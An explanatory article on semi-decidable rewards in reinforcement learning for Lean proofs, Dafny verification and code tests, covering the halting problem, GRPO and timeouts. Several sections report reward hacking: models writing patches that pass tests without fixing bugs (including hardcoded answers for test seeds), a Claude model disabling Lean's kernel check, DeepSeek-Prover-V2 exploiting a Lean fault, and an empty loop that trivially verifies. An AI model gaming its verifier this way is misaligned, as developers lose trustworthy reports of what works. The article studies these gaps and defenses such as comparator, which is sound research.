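# Semi-decidable rewards in reinforcement learning for theorem proving and program verification

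## What is a semi-decidable reward?

Language models that write mathematical proofs and computer programs learn much of that skill through reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The model produces an attempt, a checking program automatically accepts or rejects it, and the outcome becomes the reward. Many of these checks are one-sided, meaning that only one of the two outcomes is conclusive. If a proof passes its check, the statement is provable, but even a thousand failed attempts don't show that no proof exists. For software tests, the conclusive outcome is failure, since a single failed test shows that a program is wrong but it could still be wrong after passing any number of them.

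In computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer, a property is semi-decidable if some procedure always confirms the property in finite time when it holds but may run forever when it doesn't. A semi-decidable reward is a training signal for such a property. A reward of 1 confirms that the property holds, but a reward of 0 may mean only that the search stopped too early.

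### How training with a verifier works

Verifiable-reward training is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks the model's output. An older method takes the reward from a model trained to predict human ratings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, traces the usual name for verifiable-reward training to Tülu 3, a published recipe for training language models, and its popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Xin, Ren and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek used verifiable-reward training for theorem proving, with the verdicts of the proof checker Lean as the reward.

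An experiment by Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, can serve as a worked case. Tan trained a model with seven billion parameters to write programs that pass a formal check. One round of such training runs like this:

1. The training software draws a prompt. Tan's prompts held a programming task in words, a formal description of what the program must do (the specification) and an empty space for the code.
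2. The policy, which is the model under training seen as a rule for producing outputs, writes several complete attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt is a rollout. Tan's groups held eight.
3. The verifier checks every rollout. Tan lists five possible verdicts: the text does not parse, the program does not compile, the verification fails, the time runs out, or the program verifies.
4. The software turns each verdict into a number. In the simplest scheme "verified" earns 1 and everything else earns 0.
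5. The software compares each reward with the others in its group, which gives the rollout's advantage.
6. An update to the model's parameters makes the tokens (word fragments) of rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less likely. A cap on the size of the change keeps one batch from altering the policy too much.

With 16 prompts to a batch, Tan's verifier had up to 128 programs to check each time. The advantage in step 5 follows a formula from Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the training algorithm that DeepSeek-R1 made standard:

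$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over its group. If two of eight rollouts verify, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one verifies, it gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38. Each success therefore has a larger effect on the policy update when successes are rarer in the group.

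If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Gupta and Joshi note that such a group gives no gradient. It therefore contributes nothing to the model's update, whether or not the statement is provable.

### Lean, Dafny and test suites

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check them. For example, a user can state that, for natural numbers a and b, if a = b then b = a. Lean displays the goal b = a, and the user enters tactics, which are commands that close a goal or break it into smaller ones. Tan proves this statement with one tactic, `exact h.symm`, where `h` names the assumption a = b and `symm` reverses it. Lean expands the tactics into a fully explicit proof, and a small piece of code called the kernel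 checks that proof against the basic rules of the logic. According to Lean's language reference, this check keeps bugs in tactics from threatening the soundness of the system.

Dafny is a programming language in which programs can include specifications. Tan's example is a short program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, with a specification that requires the result s to equal n(n + 1)/2. The programmer also supplies a hint called a loop invariant, a fact that must hold before and after every pass of the loop. Here, the invariant is that s equals i(i + 1)/2 after i passes. Dafny translates all this into logical conditions. The invariant must hold at the start, each pass must preserve it, and at the end of the loop it must imply the required result. Dafny then passes the conditions to an SMT solver such as Z3, a program that tries to prove them automatically. This process requires a specification,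 and Metz's *Cyber Defence*, a newspaper report on companies that hope to verify the world's software with AI and Lean, gives that requirement as one reason software is harder to train on than mathematics.

A test suite is a simpler kind of verifier. It runs the program on a list of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. It needs no logic or annotations, but it checks only the listed inputs. Testing can therefore reveal bugs but never show that there are none, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked in 1970.

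### The halting problem and one-sided questions

The limits of all three verifiers come from a theorem Alan Turing proved in 1936 about the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If the program stops, running it will reveal this. While it is still running, an observer cannot tell whether it is slow or will never stop.

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops on that input. Suppose that a program H could. We could then write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H predicts stopping, and stops if H predicts looping. When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about D and no such H exists. Turing's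 own version was about whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, treat the two forms as equivalent.

The difficulty also arises for ordinary programs. For example, a program could try whole numbers x, y and z, positive and negative, in order of size, and stop when x³ + y³ + z³ = 114. Nobody had found such numbers by October 2026, according to *তিনটি ঘনসংখ্যার যোগফল কীভাবে ১১৪ হবে*, an article in the Bengali science magazine Bigganchinta. The program will stop if such numbers exist and run forever if they don't, but we could never learn that it runs forever just by watching it run. With a general test for halting, we could find out whether the numbers exist without running the program.

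A letterbox illustrates three kinds of question. Whether it contains a letter now is decidable, because looking inside always gives a yes or a no. Whether a given whole number is prime is also decidable, because a program can always work it out. Whether a letter will ever come is semi-decidable, because its arrival would confirm a yes, but an empty box today does not rule out a letter tomorrow. The formal counterpart is whether a program halts. Whether the box will stay empty forever is co-semi-decidable, which means that a no can always be confirmed in finite time but a yes may never be. A single letter would confirm the no, but the box could be empty every morning so far and still receive a letter later. "This program never halts" is also co-semi-decidable, as is "this program never violates its specification", provided that any violation would show up after finitely many steps.

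Logicians write these forms with quantifiers. Let $R(a, w)$ be a check that a program can always complete, where $a$ is a problem and $w$ is a candidate answer. The statement $\exists w\, R(a, w)$, "some candidate passes", is called $\Sigma_1$, and one passing candidate proves it. The statement $\forall w\, R(a, w)$, "every candidate passes", is called $\Pi_1$, and one failing candidate disproves it.

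A question is decidable if there is a procedure for confirming a yes and another for confirming a no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a set is decidable if one program can list its members and another can list its non-members. To check an item, one runs both programs side by side until it appears on one of the lists. Running a program confirms that it halts if it does, but halting is undecidable, so no procedure can confirm every case in which a program never halts. An observer can at best guess "never halts" and change the guess if the program stops. The guess is eventually right after at most one revision, but if the program never halts, the observer never learns that the guess is final. Logicians call such a value limit-computable.

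Kang and Kim concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so in principle an observer could follow it until it stops or repeats a state. But real machines have billions of bits, and nobody can work through all the possible states, so in practice the observer is no better off than with a machine with infinite memory.

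### Checking a proof and deciding provability

The checking question is whether a given text proves a given statement, and the much harder provability question is whether the statement has any proof. In *Gödel's Proof*, his teaching notes on the theorem, Suber warns students not to confuse an effective test for being a proof with an effective test for being a theorem, which strong systems usually lack.

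Whether a given proof is valid is decidable, because a proof is a finite sequence of steps and a program can check each step against the rules. A longer proof takes more computation to check, but the question remains decidable. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in roughly 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day the organisation that develops Lean had run the code through the checker and declared full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

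The provability question is semi-decidable, but for most of mathematics it is not decidable. Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can answer it for every statement of formal arithmetic. Later logicians extended the result to every consistent system that has axioms a program can recognise and contains a modest amount of arithmetic. Lean's logic contains more than enough arithmetic. Some weaker theories are decidable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among them the arithmetic of addition without multiplication, the elementary theory of the real numbers and elementary Euclidean geometry. In those theories, a program can always return a correct "no" when a statement is unprovable.

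A simple search shows the asymmetry. It runs the proof check on every text over an alphabet of 100 characters, in order of length, and stops at the first text that passes. Each length has finitely many texts and every check ends, so the search finds a proof if one exists. If none exists, it runs forever without giving an answer. Because provability is undecidable, no program can compute from the statement a length within which a proof must appear if one exists. With such a length, the search could stop there and answer no if no text had passed.

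The search is also impractically slow. The tactic `exact h.symm` has 12 characters, and there are 10²⁴ texts of that length. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 32 million years. A trained policy is useful because it tries promising texts first.

A better policy does not, however, remove the asymmetry between finding a proof and failing to find one. Kang and Kim proved this for any computable source of candidates, from an alphabetical list to a model trained on every proof ever written. If a system checks the source's candidates for a statement up to some computable budget and answers "no" when all of them fail, its "yes" is always correct, but its "no" is wrong for infinitely many provable statements. If it were wrong for only finitely many, correcting those answers with a stored table would give the decision procedure that Church ruled out. A better policy finds more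 proofs within the budget, but its failure to find one still doesn't show that none exists. Kang and Kim illustrate this with a catalogue of about 720 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving an internal model roughly four thousand problems. Where a manuscript includes a formal proof that Lean accepts, the formal statement is settled, but any problem the model failed to solve is as open as it was before.

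In verifiable-reward training, the reward depends on whether a given candidate passes a check. The reward in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO for Lean proofs, is typical. It is a function of a statement x and a candidate y, equal to 1 if y proves x and 0 otherwise. A reward of 0 correctly indicates that y does not prove x, but it does not show that x is unprovable.

Some training methods build in that reading. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), for example, a model learns to estimate how promising each state of an unfinished proof is. After a successful search, the states that led to the proof get the label 1 in the training data, and a random sample of the others gets the label 0, though some of those others may well have proofs that the search never tried. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun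 (2026) reward single tactics as well as whole proofs. They interpret their scheme as an approximation to one that values each partial proof by the probability that it can be completed. That probability depends on which prover tries to complete the proof and how long it tries.

*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (2026) distinguishes ordinary provability, the existence of a proof, from provability within a limited search budget. A prover's success rate measures the latter. The difference matters in training because a policy's success rate on a statement can rise from 0 to 1 during a run even though the statement was provable from the start.

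A failure can still be statistical evidence that a statement is unprovable. Suppose that half the statements in a set are provable and that the policy proves 90% of those within its budget. If it fails on a statement, there is about a 9% chance that the statement is provable. If the policy proves only 10% of the provable statements, that chance is about 47%. To tell which of the two policies one has, one must know, independently of the verdicts, which statements have proofs.

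Dafny's verifier searches for proofs as well as checking them. A Lean rollout must contain a proof, or at least the tactics that generate one, whereas a Dafny rollout contains a program and some hints, and the SMT solver must find the rest. As Tan observes, a correct program can therefore fail to verify because it lacks a strong enough invariant. Both kinds of verifier also have time limits in training. Kim and Yun allowed Lean 15 seconds. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* that such limits can withhold the reward from proofs that may be correct.

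## What does a pass or a fail certify?

Training rewards a program that passes its tests just as it rewards a proof that passes a proof checker such as Lean. A pass from Lean establishes that the output proves the formal statement, but a wrong program can pass its tests and be rewarded too.

### A sorting function and a failed proof

Suppose a policy has to write a Python function that sorts a list of numbers, and it writes `sorted(set(xs))`. The call to `set` removes repeated numbers, but the function still passes a suite of twenty tests if none of the lists contains a repeated number. A twenty-first test with the input [3, 1, 3] exposes the mistake, because the function returns [1, 3] instead of [1, 3, 3]. This one failure proves that the function is wrong, even though it passed the other twenty tests.

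Suppose the policy has to prove the Lean theorem from the previous section, that if a = b then b = a. It writes `exact h` instead of `exact h.symm`, and Lean rejects the attempt because `h` has the two sides in the wrong order, even though the theorem is true.

If the program always stops, "this program is wrong" is a $\Sigma_1$ claim, just like "this statement is provable". The list [3, 1, 3] shows that the program is wrong, just as `exact h.symm` shows that the statement is provable.

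Passing tests is evidence that a program is correct. Suppose a program is wrong on 5% of possible inputs and the tests are drawn independently at random from those inputs. The program then passes three tests with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. It passes twenty tests with probability 36% and 105 tests with probability 0.5%. But real tests are rarely random draws. Whoever wrote the twenty sorting tests didn't think of repeated numbers, and a hundred more tests by the same person might not include any either.

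| Verdict | What it establishes | What it leaves open | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof | The formal statement is provable | Whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant | The checking set-up is sound, and the proof relies on no axioms beyond the standard ones |
| Rejected proof | This text does not prove the statement | Whether another text does | The checker finished its work, in the Lean version for which the policy wrote the proof |
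| Failed test | The program is wrong on this input | How it behaves on other inputs | The expected output is right, and the task allows this input |
| Passed suite | The program is right on the listed inputs | How it behaves on all other inputs | The expected outputs are right, and the program could not tamper with the tests |

When Dafny accepts a program, this certifies that the program meets its specification, just as accepting a proof certifies its theorem. A program that Dafny rejects may still be correct.

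### Wrong programs that pass their tests

An early measurement of how often tests miss mistakes used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that was then a standard benchmark for language models. HumanEval had about ten tests per problem on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised this to about 764, 80 times as many. They asked ChatGPT for about 30 difficult inputs per problem, produced up to a thousand more by making small random changes to those, and compared each program's outputs with those of a reference solution.

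Almost all of the 26 models scored lower under the extended tests than under the original ones. The share of problems solved fell from 88.4% to 76.2% for GPT-4 and from 73.2% to 63.4% for ChatGPT. The largest relative drop, 28.9%, came when each model had a hundred attempts at a problem. A problem counts as solved in that setting if any of the hundred programs passes, so there are more chances for a wrong program to pass the tests.

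One of ChatGPT's mistakes resembles the sorting function above. The task was to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, without repeats. ChatGPT's function sorted the elements and then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The elements happened to come out in the right order on the original test inputs, but they came out in the wrong order on an extended test in which both lists were [6, 8, 1].

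Those problems are small and the models are old, but tests for large programs have the same weakness. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a repair must pass. For 49 of its tasks, Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 try to write patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. The model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, the repair that the project's developers adopted. Rajan then ran the passing patches and the reference fix on 6 to 12 further inputs per task and looked for differences.

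On 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%), the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. One such patch changed some security settings only for the exact file names in the test. Gupta and Joshi's survey, which cites an earlier version of the audit, gives a higher figure of 28.5%. Rajan has since lowered the rate because, on three of the tasks, the only "attacks" that passed were the reference fix or a trivial rewording of it.

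The rate also depends on the attacking model. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose to 57.8%, averaged over three runs, when the model saw an excerpt of the reference fix, and it was 32.0% when the model saw none of the fix. A patch that differs from the reference fix isn't always wrong, because a bug can have several valid repairs. If we count only differences on inputs that the bug report describes, the rates are 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the excerpt.

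An attacker searching for wrong patches will find more of them than a policy trying to fix the bug, so Rajan also examined patches that tests had already accepted into training data. The coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from 5,016 recorded repair attempts, and its developers had kept only attempts whose patches passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the patches that differed from the reference fix. Of these, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer on an input that the bug report described, and a language model that reviewed those cases judged 60 of them to be wrong fixes, or 6.9% of the patches run. A second reviewing model judged more of the fixes wrong. The rate is 6.4% if we count only the fixes that both models called wrong, and 10.5% if we count those that either did. No human labelled the cases. One of the wrong patches checked for the random seeds that the test used and returned answers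 from a stored table.

Rajan found wrong fixes in 2.3% of a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, a more recent collection of rewarded attempts. These rates are far below the attack rates and are a better guide to what a policy was rewarded for in practice. The attack rates indicate how often a policy could get a wrong patch past the tests if it started to look for shortcuts. Human repair work doesn't entirely prevent this. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and Rajan's attacker still got a wrong patch past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

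### Training on weak tests

If tests reward some wrong programs, the policy might learn to write more of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this by training the same small model under two sets of tests, changing only the tests. The 250 training tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. One arm of the experiment based the reward on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on a separate set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Zhang trained the model five times in each arm, with different random seeds, for 400 steps of GRPO each time.

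The original, weaker tests inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points but did little harm to the models' performance on new tasks. When Zhang scored both arms on held-out problems with the larger kind of test suite, the models trained on the weaker tests did only 0.20 points worse. The statistical upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

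The GRPO formula helps explain why. If correct and wrong programs in the same group both pass, they get the same reward and hence the same advantage, so the update does not favor the wrong ones. The problem arises when every passing program in a group is wrong. For example, if two of eight rollouts pass and both contain a bug, each gets an advantage of about +1.73, the same as two correct programs would. All the passing programs were wrong in 11.9% of the groups that had at least one pass.

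Even so, rewarded wrong programs did not become more common during training, including when it was continued to 800 steps. Zhang also sampled from the untrained models, which already made the same mistakes on the same tasks. Training with weak tests seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected rather than introduced new ones. Zhang repeated the design with two other models, but all three had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and the tasks were short, so the results are reassuring only at about that scale. A stronger policy that could read the tests or guess their contents would have more ways to exploit them.

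Zhang also found that the weakest tests are easy to identify in advance. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the share that failed the larger set. Tasks with a higher share tended to have more reward go to false positives during training (rank correlation 0.80). A developer could use this check to decide which test suites to strengthen before training.

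### Correct programs that fail

A failed test shows only that the program's output differs from the test's expected output, and sometimes the expected output is wrong.

Liu and colleagues found mistakes in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. One was supposed to check whether a date was valid, but it rejected 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. If a test took its expected answer for that date from this solution, a correct program would fail the test. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which found that at least 59.4% of the tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

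More tests reduce the number of wrong programs that pass, but each new test can also be wrong. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block the attacks on SWE-bench Verified, the reference fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, a defect rate of 61.9%. To catch such defects, Rajan ran each new test on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, and counted it as a repair only if the reference fix passed and the wrong patch failed.

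In the MBPP experiment, too, a failed test did not always mean that the program was wrong. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs from the main model that had been rewarded but failed the larger test set, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Causes of the other failures included extra tests that rejected correct code, inputs that the task did not allow, and limits on time or memory.

### What an accepted proof leaves open

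An accepted proof likewise depends on a formal statement that a person or a model wrote beforehand. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes this statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the intended one. The formal version of a mathematical problem may omit a condition or half of the question.

Suppose, for example, that the specification for the sorting function requires only that the output be in ascending order. The faulty function `sorted(set(xs))` and a function that always returns an empty list both meet that requirement, so Dafny would correctly accept a proof for either. The specification must also require that the output be a permutation of the input, with every number appearing as often as it did before, to rule out both functions.

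In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask models to write and verify 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Experts wrote the specifications, and for some of the hardest tasks the researchers tested the specifications by removing one clause at a time and showing that each removal let in unintended behaviour. Even so, verified programs didn't always do what the task asked. In Dafny, Google's Gemini-3 Flash produced programs that verified for 55.8% of the tasks, but only 40.3% also passed a check by a language model that compared the program with the task description. Some of the programs that failed this check used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which the specification did not forbid. Others verified by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. The size of the gap depends partly on the judging model, which can make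 mistakes.

The other assumption is that the checking set-up is sound. Lean's kernel is small, but the training software usually reads only the final report of the whole Lean system, so a fault outside the kernel can produce a report of success for a proof the kernel never accepted. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes such a fault in versions of Lean before 4.20. The tactic `apply?` searches the library for a result that fits the current goal. In certain circumstances it left a gap in the proof, and a second error stopped Lean before the theorem reached the kernel. Lean gave no warning, so the attempt looked like a success to a training program.

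DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that DeepSeek trained to write Lean proofs, produced at least three such "proofs" for benchmark problems. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Their three cases show that a trained prover used this loophole, but not that the reward taught it to. One of Rajan's attacks is stronger evidence that models can find such loopholes. A Claude model that had read a task's verifier got a false pass by defining a tactic that switched off the kernel's check, but Rajan had asked it to look for a way to get past the verifier.

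Lean's developers fixed the `apply?` fault, but they deliberately accepted another weakness in exchange for speed. Some statements can be settled by calculation, such as that a particular large number is prime. With the tactic `decide`, Lean does the calculation within its logic and the kernel checks the result. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom. This can be much faster, but the proof is then only as reliable as the compiler and any hand-written code that replaces the standard definitions. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, bugs in those components have produced proofs of `False`, a statement that implies every other statement. A policy that discovered such a bug could collect the reward for any theorem.

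### Stricter checking with comparator

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The check marks beside a theorem in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted its proof, but the proof may use an unfinished lemma. A command that prints the theorem's axioms reveals such gaps by listing a special axiom if any part of the proof is missing. Since version 4.29, it also lists a separate axiom for each calculation that `native_decide` performed. The `lean4checker` tool runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches theorems that some code added without a check.

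These checks suit authors who are trying to write a valid proof and may make honest mistakes. For proofs that may be deliberately deceptive, the manual recommends a stricter tool called comparator, and it places AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in this category. Comparator works as follows:

1. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which contains the formal statement and a blank in place of the proof.
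2. The prover submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution inside a sandbox, where any code hidden in the file cannot affect the rest of the computer, and exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge exactly, and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
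5. The kernel checks the exported proof. In the strictest setting, several kernels by different programmers must all accept it.

*Comparator*'s sandbox and export tool are separate programs that the user has to install, according to its page on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages. The second kernel is optional, but the Lean Language Reference advises always using the setting with several kernels for proofs that might be malicious. A bug in one kernel then does no harm unless the others share it.

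Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend the strictest available checks for training rewards, although they doubt that comparator would have caught the `apply?` fault. The manual's description of comparator suggests that it would have. In the faulty cases, Lean had dropped the theorem before it reached the kernel, so there should have been no finished proof for comparator to export.

Even with comparator, a user has to trust Lean's logic, the sandbox and comparator's own code, and to assume that no single bug affects all the kernels. The user also has to read the challenge file and decide whether its statement is the right one. These assumptions are much smaller than those behind a passed test suite, where the user has to trust the program's behaviour on every untested input.

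### Combining tests and proofs

A verifier could test inputs and check candidate proofs in parallel, stopping when it finds either an input on which the program fails or a proof that the program is correct. For the faulty sorting function, the tests would eventually find a failing input, a list with a repeated number. For a corrected version, the proof search would find a proof if one existed.

Using both a verifier and tests also helps reveal mistakes in the specification. If Dafny accepts `sorted(set(xs))` under the weak specification but the function fails the test [3, 1, 3], the specification and the test cannot both describe the task correctly, and someone has to decide which one to change.

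If a program has few possible inputs, tests alone can show whether it is correct. A function of a single byte has 256 possible inputs, so it is correct if it passes on all of them. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years.

With unlimited inputs, the combined search for a failing input or a proof cannot always give an answer, because of the halting problem. Take any program P, and let f(n) run P for n steps and return 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. Let the specification require f to return 0 for every n. Each test of f finishes, and f meets its specification exactly when P never stops. If every correct program had a proof of correctness, the combined search would always end with the right verdict on f, and we could use it to find out whether any program ever stops. Turing proved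 that no method can do this. So in any proof system that proves only true statements, some correct programs have no proof of correctness, and for those programs both searches run forever.

It can be hard to tell whether a particular program is one of these. Suppose a function takes n, tries all whole numbers between −n and n in the unsolved equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 114, and returns 1 if it finds a solution and 0 otherwise. The specification again requires the answer 0 for every n. A failing test would reveal a solution, and a proof of correctness would show that none exists. Until someone finds one or the other, the verdict is unknown.

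A search for counterexamples can serve as the tests when the target is a theorem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a tool that looks for concrete values that make a Lean statement false, and Isabelle, another proof assistant, has had such tools for years, called Nitpick and Quickcheck. They work best on claims about every object of some kind, because a single exception refutes such a claim. They are less help with a statement such as "there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2", because no single number could refute it. Rejecting that statement conclusively would require a proof of its negation, and a failed search for that proof is inconclusive, like any failed proof search.

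In training, both searches also have to stop after a set time. An unknown verdict may then mean that the program has a bug no test has reached, that it is correct and has a proof no one has found, or that it is correct but no proof exists. The training software receives the same result in all three cases and has to convert it into a numerical reward.

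## What can a reward say about a program that may never halt?

The tests in the last section all assumed that the program finishes, but some programs don't. Suppose a policy writes this Python function:

```
def countdown(n):
    while n != 0:
        n = n - 2
    return n
```

`countdown(10)` reaches 0 after five passes of the loop and stops. `countdown(7)` goes from 1 to −1, so it skips 0 and never stops. You can confirm that `countdown(10)` halts by running it, but you can't confirm that `countdown(7)` runs forever by running it, however long you wait.

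### What a time limit measures

Training software can't wait forever, so it stops each test run after a set time. This replaces the question "does the program halt?" with "does it finish within, say, ten seconds on this computer?". The new question is decidable, because ten seconds of waiting always gives the answer. Finishing within the limit proves that a program halts, but a program that runs out of time may be endless or just slow. For example, a simple recursive program computes each Fibonacci number by calling itself for the two numbers before it. For the hundredth, it makes about 1.1 × 10²¹ calls, which takes about 36,000 years at a billion calls per second. The program would eventually return the right answer, but a ten-second limit treats it the same as `countdown(7)`.

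Whether a timeout is a real failure depends on the task. Programming contests set a time limit as part of the problem, so a program that exceeds it has failed. If the task asks only for a correct program, a timeout leaves the outcome unknown, and a reward of 0 is a guess that the program is incorrect.

Many training systems use the same time limit for every task. A teaching example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows 3 seconds. *Code-A1* (2026), which trains one model to write programs and another to write tests for them, allows 10 seconds so that slow runs don't hold up training. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit for each problem at three times the running time of a reference solution, with a minimum of 10 seconds and a maximum of 30, partly to stop infinite loops.

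Time limits are much longer when the policy writes programs that train machine-learning models. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) stops such programs after 600 seconds, but allows 1,200 for four tasks with large datasets. Almost no honest attempt at those four could finish in 600 seconds, so under the shorter limit the reward would have depended more on the size of the dataset than on the quality of the program.

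A timeout usually gets the same score as a wrong answer. The textbook's code returns 0 for both. *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, describes a reward of 1 for a program that passes all its tests within the time and memory limits and −1 for any other. The GRPO formula gives the same advantages whether failures get 0 or −1, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) describes a finer scale for C++ programs, in which a program that crashes or times out gets between −1 and 0, depending partly on how many checks it passed.

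With a pass-or-fail reward, an endless loop, a wrong answer and a correct but slow program all get the same advantage, about −0.58 each if two of eight rollouts pass. Training then discourages slow programs along with endless ones, which is often what the developers want. Li and colleagues describe a program that relied on dividing very large integers and passed 84% of its tests before it ran out of time. The program would have halted eventually, because such divisions always end, but it needed a different algorithm rather than a small repair. Li and colleagues count inefficient programs like this one among those that lead a policy away from a full solution.

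A run can also fail to finish because the sandbox has broken down. *Code-A1*'s software retries up to five times, then gives the unresponsive rollouts a reward of 0. This is meant to give every rollout in the group the same reward, and so an advantage of zero. But if only one of eight rollouts is unresponsive and two others pass, the unresponsive one gets an advantage of −0.58, like any failure. Mishra and colleagues avoid this penalty by giving a rollout with an infrastructure error the average score of the valid rollouts in its group, which makes its advantage zero.

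Time limits can also help train models to write fast programs. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a program earns credit for speed as well as correctness. With this reward, the share of problems that the model CWM solved correctly and at least as fast as the median human solution rose from 30.7% to 50.4%, without loss of correctness.

Chambon and colleagues treated timeouts differently in correctness tests and speed tests. They removed generated correctness tests on which more than 20% of known correct solutions timed out, because the test was probably at fault. A cap on removals kept some of these tests in. For speed tests, they allowed up to 90% of correct solutions to time out, because a test that only fast programs finish helps distinguish them from slow ones.

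They also found that when the time limit is short, the result depends on the computer as much as on the program. When they reran unchanged code on the busy training machines, its speed ranking against human solutions moved by 41.2 percentage points on average. With a ten-second limit, results from those machines nearly matched results from isolated ones, but with limits below one second, they diverged. A longer limit is therefore more reliable for catching endless loops, though each loop then wastes more computing time.

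### Partial and total correctness

A formal verifier such as Dafny analyzes a program without running it, so it can prove facts about runs of any length. Which facts it proves depends on how correctness is defined. A specification usually has a precondition, which limits the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result.

A program is partially correct if its result meets the postcondition whenever its input meets the precondition and the program halts. It is totally correct if it also halts on every input that meets the precondition.

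The difference matters for rewards because an endless loop is partially correct for any specification. Suppose a policy answers the sorting task from the last section with this Dafny method:

```
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures IsSorted(ys) && multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
{
  while true { }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition, here the last section's full specification for sorting, which requires ascending order and a permutation of the input. The method does nothing, yet its partial correctness is easy to prove with the statement "true" as the loop invariant. The invariant holds before the loop, and every pass preserves it. The verifier must then show that the postcondition follows when the invariant holds and the loop condition is false. But the loop condition is `true`, so assuming it is false is a contradiction, from which any postcondition follows.

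A stronger specification would not help, because the endless loop meets every requirement, even "1 = 2". If the reward depended on partial correctness alone, a policy could collect the full reward on every task with the same empty loop. If one rollout in a group of eight tried this first and the other seven failed, it would get an advantage of about +2.65.

Tests don't have this loophole, because a program that runs forever never returns an output to compare with the expected one. But a passing test shows termination only for the input tested, as `countdown(10)` illustrates. A proof of total correctness covers all permitted inputs.

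### Proving that a program halts

A proof of total correctness must show that the program halts. The usual way is to find a termination measure, a quantity that decreases at each loop pass or recursive call and cannot decrease forever. A natural number works because one that starts at 18 can decrease at most 18 times before it reaches 0. An integer that may become negative doesn't work because it can decrease forever, as n does in `countdown(7)`, where the loop never ends.

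Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers a and b is a good example. It works on a pair (a, b):

1. If b is 0, the answer is a.
2. Otherwise, divide a by b, call the remainder r, and start again with the pair (b, r).

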